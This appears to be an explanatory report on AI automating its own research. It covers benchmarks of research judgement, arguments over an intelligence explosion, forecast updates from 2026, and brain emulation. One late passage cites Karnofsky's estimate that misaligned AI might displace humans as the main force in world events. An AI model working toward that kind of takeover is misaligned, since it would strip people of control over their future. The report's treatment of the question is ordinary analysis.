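Imitation should be weakest at judgement, because records seldom show why a researcher chose one project over another, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was right. Anthropic tested a small version of this skill using sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unproductive direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see the rest of the session, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Claude Mythos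 Preview's suggestion was judged better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025.

The researcher had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers go off course at one decision in ten, the two win rates together imply that a model would have the better suggestion about 24 per cent of the time. It would win more than half the time only if researchers were wrong at more than 68 per cent of their decisions. Such a model is useful for a second opinion once somebody has noticed that a project is stuck.

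Judging whole projects is even harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models share experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Claude wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and about which the researchers felt strongly. Human researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

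With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 per cent, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. The top score of 60 per cent may be partly luck, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. The test is too small to show whether this kind of judgement improves along with other abilities.

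The human standard is also unreliable, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before their discussions. Fable 5 also reached 69 per cent on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion, and the models had no chance to discuss and revise.

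In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025. Instead of relying on experts' opinions, they compared the proposals with the papers people published in 2026. Human papers often share a problem or method with one another, and this overlap served as the human level. The AI proposals reached about 26 per cent of that level in the literature they cited and 18 per cent in their ideas. Even with groups of agents up to 17 times larger, the overlap levelled off well below the human level.

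The agents often found the same problems as people, but seldom the same approach. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were not simply ahead of their time. AI proposals in general fell furthest behind human papers on expected success. The study used general models that had not been trained to imitate these communities, so models trained to do so might come closer.

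Anthropic reported a similar fault in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 in biology, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The model overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered.

AI does far better when it can learn from results. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well models and people plan experiments, while a separate AI, the same for all of them, writes the code and runs the experiments. Each attempt at one of eight AI research tasks gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. The study compared the models with the best attempt at each task by 24 human experts. A model that reaches in 20 hours a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The best models' multiplier had been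 doubling about every three months since December 2025.

The final scores doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problem and chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results. Within those limits, the models already chose experiments better than good human researchers did. Developers still have to rely mainly on copying experts for choosing which problem to work on, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

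### Whether an imitation can outdo its models

A perfect imitation of a researcher does what she would have done, so it misses the ideas she would have missed. Training that rewards only resemblance would count finding one of those ideas as a mistake. An imperfect imitation adds its own errors. On this argument, a system built from records of human work can approach the level of the people in the records but can't exceed it.

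The feedback loop doesn't require simulated researchers to surpass human ones. Karnofsky's PASTA only has to match them, and the growth then comes from speed and numbers, as it would with digital people. But this argument assumes a complete imitation. If the copies lack a good researcher's judgement about which problems matter, even a thousand of them will need someone else to supply it.

A model that imitates many researchers can also be more accurate than one that imitates a single researcher. Suppose nine researchers each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and their mistakes are independent. Their most common answer is right 90 per cent of the time, so a model that learned to give it would be more reliable than any of them. The gain shrinks if the researchers all trained in the same tradition and make the same mistakes.

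Searching through many ideas offers a larger gain. Even if only one in sixteen of a researcher's ideas is good, an imitation can produce sixteen in a few minutes, and the difficulty is picking the good one. Suppose a judge compares the ideas in pairs in a knockout tournament, so that the good idea has to win four comparisons. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time, like the best model on TASTE, would pick the good idea 13 per cent of the time. A judge who matched the human rate of 77 per cent would pick it 35 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for a random choice. TASTE used only pairs with clear differences, so real choices would probably be harder.

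A reliable way to check results therefore helps AI improve more than a better imitation of researchers does. AlphaGo first learned Go from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, and it beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. Anthropic regularly has its models speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program about 4 times faster, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average. AI's results in mathematics also came in a field where a computer can check the answer.

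The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, at under $3 each on average. The physicists who set the problems first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. A faithful imitation of those physicists would have reproduced the mistakes. However, people chose the problems, which called for known methods.

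An artificial scientist doesn't have to begin as an imitation. The robot scientist Adam, for example, didn't learn from records of people at work. According to Wang and Barabási (2020), in *Meet Adam, the “Scientist” Who Never Sleeps*, it started from a model of yeast metabolism and a database of genes. It formed and tested 20 hypotheses about what particular genes do, and its experiments supported 12. Six of these were already in the literature, though missing from its database. Adam's discoveries were real but modest, since its makers had set up the problem in a way that already contained most of the possible answers.

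When nothing can check the answer, developers have to reward what human experts approve of, so the experts' judgment becomes a new ceiling. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research on making AI safe includes many such tasks, and that neither the human reviewers nor the AI agents would catch systematic errors in them. Generating more proposals and picking the highest-scored could make this worse. Ten thousand proposals will include a few good ones and a few with errors that reviewers tend to miss, and the reviewers may score both equally high.

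## How likely it is, and which would come first

Published forecasts for AI that can do research on its own run from 2027 to the middle of the century. They differ partly because people are forecasting different events. AI could learn to do all of a researcher's work without causing runaway growth, if ideas got harder to find fast enough. The pace of AI progress could also double or triple while people still chose the projects. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly everything, would take more than either that speedup or the automation of a researcher's work.

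### Karnofsky's odds

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) put the chance of something like PASTA at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky's *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* gives the basic reason for expecting it at all, which is that human brains are common and don't seem to need rare materials, so people should eventually be able to reproduce what brains do.

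He knew many readers would find this too wild to believe, so he asked what odds someone would give before looking at any evidence about AI, and how much evidence it would take to move from those odds to his own figures.

Counting centuries gives the least favourable starting point. Karnofsky thought PASTA could make this the most important century, a description that can fit only one. If humanity's past and future together last between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the odds that it is ours are between one in a thousand and one in 100,000. He replied that this century is visibly unusual, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history. Even then he got only to about one in a thousand, far below his own estimate of 15 to 30 per cent.

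Another approach uses only the fact that people began trying to build such AI in 1956 and had not succeeded by 2021. A standard rule gives the chance of success next year as 1 ÷ (N + 2) after N years of failure. After 65 years, that is 1.5 per cent for the next year and about 19 per cent over the next fifteen. These figures are too high, because the rule assumes a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. An Open Philanthropy report that adapted the rule, counting researchers and computing power as well as years, gave 8 per cent by 2036, 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100.

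Raising the probability of PASTA this century from 20 per cent to two thirds takes evidence that is eight times as likely if PASTA is coming this century as if it isn't. The much higher hundredfold requirement applies to the claim that automating research will be the most important event in history. The arguments about the feedback loop need only the claim that AI will automate research.

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and if AI were about to multiply that rate, growth should already be picking up. This economic objection made Karnofsky sceptical of dates before 2036, but he thought the longer record of accelerating growth weakened it for later dates.

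In a 2017 survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their probabilities (about 20 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2060 and 70 per cent by 2100) almost match Karnofsky's, but they support his forecast less than this suggests because the researchers' answers were inconsistent. The median date was about 2061 for machines doing every task and about 2104 for automating AI research, which is one of those tasks. Karnofsky concluded that the researchers hadn't thought very hard about the questions.

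Critics objected that his terms were too vague to forecast. He defined "transformative AI" as AI powerful enough to create a qualitatively different future, and a longer version of the definition compared it to the Industrial Revolution. The world economy nearly tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so ordinary computers might already qualify. PASTA is more specific, but its definition sets no threshold for how much science must speed up. The automated share of research could rise slowly from 90 to 99 per cent over many years while growth continued at its usual pace.

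Karnofsky accepted that the terms were imprecise, but said that he knew no better way to describe something important, and that enough automation would speed up science dramatically. The critics still have a point, since nobody could settle a bet on his estimate for 2036. Later forecasters mostly chose events that people could verify.

### Forecasts of measurable events

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If it normally grew tenfold in a year, tripling the rate would mean thousandfold growth in a year. The specialists gave a median chance of 20 per cent and the superforecasters 8 per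 cent.

With groups this small, one or two people could have moved either median. Gaps in this direction are common, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that experts and superforecasters mostly agree, but that when they differ, the experts usually expect more progress. That may be because experts know more, or because people who already expect a lot from AI are more likely to become experts on it.

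On at least one question, though, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, and even they may have been too cautious. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the public said 2037. Early that year, METR had already measured four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and the figure had been doubling every few months. The same experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it came at all, was 2050. Experts who put eight-hour tasks too late could easily have put general intelligence too late as well, but general intelligence may also depend on abilities that task length doesn't measure.

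People inside the companies expect much earlier dates. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that AI would build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028. OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast, and both companies gain if investors believe such dates. Clark's estimate is also about what AI can do, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that people might keep doing research after AI could replace them, because of regulation or slow adoption.

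### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled changed many forecasts within days. The biggest change came from the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research.

The AI Futures Project's dates had already moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. A few months later, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

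On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The group also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

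They reached the date by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift from each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
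| Run the group's model many times and keep the runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Do the same, but also require a 1.2-fold speed-up in May | Later than February 2027 |

The methods in this table share much of their evidence, so their agreement means less than it seems to. Most depend on Anthropic's records or staff surveys, or on METR's judgement that AI alone had raised the company's pace about 1.7-fold. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model gave a speedup that large less than a 4 per cent chance by November. They reasonably treat the surprise as a reason to expect earlier dates, but such a large miss also makes the model a weaker guide to what comes next. They looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion.

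Toby Ord reads the public test scores differently, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI risk. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI still caused 80 per cent of the extra speed, it would have sped up progress about 1.3-fold, at the top of the range that Greenblatt had predicted for the year. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the test scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it.

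If Ord is right, the forecasts are too early, but Anthropic's statements suggest otherwise. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company said it had now crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one year, judging partly by what it expected from its next models.

Other forecasters changed their estimates less, or for other reasons. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave Greenblatt's view that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend. He now says he was seriously wrong, and thinks METR's assessment makes superintelligence within one to two years much more likely. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat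 under 50 per cent, and worries that people are starting to treat a possibility as the baseline. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

Dwarkesh Patel doubted in 2025 that models would soon learn on the job, but AI's progress in mathematics changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030. He accepts that AI is far better at proving theorems than at inventing new fields. Mathematicians mind this because they want understanding, but an AI company only needs a training recipe that works. Much of its research involves combining known ideas and testing them persistently, which AI already does well. Among his evidence that AI companies are handing over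 such work is Anthropic's report that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised it.

The comparison with mathematics is strongest for research that gives quick feedback. Checking a proof takes almost no resources, but testing an idea about the initial training of a large model may take thousands of chips running for weeks.

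### Why the loop might stay weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress, but denies that this will lead to runaway acceleration. He argues that each equal step in capability takes exponentially more resources and that ideas keep getting harder to find, so better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. From the data available in September 2026, he concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

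Naam's loop has a strength of between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining. The rough calibration gives 0.56 if the engineers' fourfold uplift applies to all of research, and 0.19 if it applies only to labour, which is a third of research. Naam's pessimism is therefore at the low end of the range that the data allow. Whether that pessimism remains justified depends on how fast the loop is strengthening, and a loop with a strength of 0.2 would reach 1 in less than three doublings.

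Two weeks after METR's assessment, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) added evidence from other companies, comparing the length of tasks that AI can do on benchmarks and in real use. Figures from inside the companies show AI succeeding 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI. One reason for the gap is that benchmark tasks have clear right answers. Another is that METR times them by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Naam also finds that the length of tasks AI could do in real use at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

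This is good evidence against a superhuman researcher arriving in 2027, since such a system would have to run projects lasting months, but it is weaker evidence against AI speeding up research. A researcher who can give AI a hundred 15-minute tasks a day, and check the results, may get much more done even if it fails at a fifth of them.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Some of that spending presumably pays for running AI agents, so their finding doesn't show how much AI contributed. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) makes a similar distinction between engineering and research. Lambert expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this would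 make experiments far easier but would not make the resulting models dramatically different in nature.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the measured gains are in the right abilities. Developers train and test models on the same kind of checkable problem, which leaves out deciding what to investigate. He also thinks a closed loop would run short of variety, because agents with the same training tend to converge on the same ideas.

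His main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers took the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to AI agents without the papers. The people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments, but they didn't take feedback well or notice when an approach had failed.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers the point about checkable tasks. AI research has measures of general progress, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods developed to improve one measure also tend to help elsewhere. For example, engineers invented the transformer for translation, but it also proved good at generating images. Patel adds that improving the training text mostly takes skill in AI research,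 not expertise in the subject matter.

Salvaggio's microphone is a poor comparison for a laboratory whose agents run experiments, because each result gives them new information. The comparison fits better where nobody can test the ideas and one copy of a model judges another. Patel's reply shows that a loop could improve AI in general even if its agents were bad at choosing their own questions, as long as people keep choosing the measures.

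The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI would grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond any human. Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it: good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up the rest, and physical limits eventually constrain progress. He also points out that in areas such as chess and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. In his view, the best-known philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion assume sustained fast growth without establishing it.

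An older post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows how much diminishing returns could matter. Suppose a machine's rate of improvement rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine scoring 10 million would then improve itself just seven times as fast as one scoring 10, and its intelligence would grow almost linearly. The post argues that machine design very plausibly works this way, and that the burden of proof is on anyone predicting an intelligence explosion.

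On the Epoch index, each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of points, as Thorstad would expect. But if each point also raises research effort by a fixed percentage, steady gains in points mean exponential growth in research effort. Whether an explosion follows then depends on that percentage and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Estimates of the latter for AI software fall on both sides of the threshold for an explosion, so they don't support Good's claim that one would "unquestionably" happen, or confidence that it won't. Physical limits matter less here, because they determine where growth ends rather than whether it starts.

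### Emulations first, or automated science first

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected brain emulations within about a century and other kinds of human-level AI much later. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their specialities had come towards human ability in twenty years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that pace the rest would take two to four centuries. Emulation would need better scanners, models of brain cells and cheaper computers, but no theory of how thought works.

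Karnofsky expected the opposite order. PASTA would come first, and digital people would be among the technologies it produced.

Progress in deep learning has so far supported Karnofsky's view. Hanson thought emulation had an advantage because it could copy a mind's abilities without anyone having to understand them. Language models have a version of the same advantage, but they learn from text instead of copying brain tissue. Text was already digital, and companies could sell each improved model, whereas customers wouldn't pay for a half-finished emulation.

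In 2021, emulation seemed to have a better chance of coming first. Linear interpolation between Karnofsky's figures for 2036 and 2060 gives only about a 30 per cent chance of PASTA before 2048. Schons's schedule has the first human emulation in the late 2040s if all goes well, so someone who believed both would have expected emulation first. On the forecasts of November 2026, other AI would have to arrive about twenty years late for emulation to come first.

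For emulated people to start the acceleration, then, other AI would have to stall for decades on something that people can do. The best candidate is judging which problems are worth years of work. AI would have to keep failing at this despite larger models, better training and every attempt to learn it from results, and human researchers, who already have this judgement, would have to be too few to keep the loop going. Scientists would also have to emulate a brain that goes on learning, without much help from the stalled AI. And each emulated brain would have to need far fewer than Schons's 20,000 chips, or only a few emulated researchers could run.

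A long, deliberate pause in AI development could have the same effect. If governments stopped the training of stronger models for thirty years but let neuroscience continue, emulation might catch up. Governments might then have to regulate emulation too, because emulated researchers could restart the loop the pause was meant to stop.

A system that learns as people do could start the acceleration with less warning. Byrnes's scenario requires language models to level off and somebody to find the brain's learning method, or one like it. The chance of this is hard to estimate because little visible progress would come before it. The scenario becomes less likely if language models learn to master new subjects from few examples, since a brain-like method would then add nothing.

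Whether simulated researchers have already come first depends on what counts as simulation. The models that now speed up AI research began by learning to continue human writing. If that counts as simulating human researchers, simulated researchers already drive part of the loop, though these models have since moved away from imitation. If simulation means a faithful copy of one researcher, it has played no part yet, and nobody has shown that such a copy does better research than a general model.

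Digital people would come second if some other AI could do the research first. That AI would still have to wait for the slow steps of scanning and testing brains, so digital people might come a year or more after it. They might also come much later, since a company with good artificial researchers doesn't need emulated ones for research, though people might want emulations for other reasons, such as surviving their own deaths. Karnofsky gave at least a 50 per cent chance that, soon after PASTA, digital people, misaligned AI or something else would replace present-day humans as the main force in world events. He gave no separate figure for digital people, though his estimate is sometimes taken as a forecast of them.

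The table uses the four kinds of artificial researcher to show what would move these estimates.

| Kind | What it still lacks | Main obstacle | Evidence that would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI not modelled on people | Judgement about which problems to work on, and reliability on long, untidy projects | Slow or missing feedback on open-ended work, and a limited supply of chips for experiments | Earlier: company records showing at least 15 per cent more research effort per point on the Epoch index. Later: real tasks inside the companies staying under an hour through 2027 |
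| Imitation of particular researchers | The reasons behind their choices, and accuracy when the question changes | People seldom write those reasons down, and small errors build up over a long project | Earlier: a model trained on a scientist's notes up to one date that predicts her next projects better than her colleagues can |
| AI that learns as people do | A way to learn a subject from few examples and keep learning without forgetting | Nobody knows what structure a newborn brain starts with, and testing a whole upbringing is slow | Earlier: a small model that masters a new science from a textbook. Less needed: a language model that does the same |
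| Brain emulation | A complete working emulation of any animal, and the rules by which synapses change | Recording living brains and waiting for tissue to change, at a cost of billions of dollars | Earlier: an emulated fly or mouse that learns a new task as the animal does, or a scanner that can map a living brain. Later: failure with a fully recorded worm |
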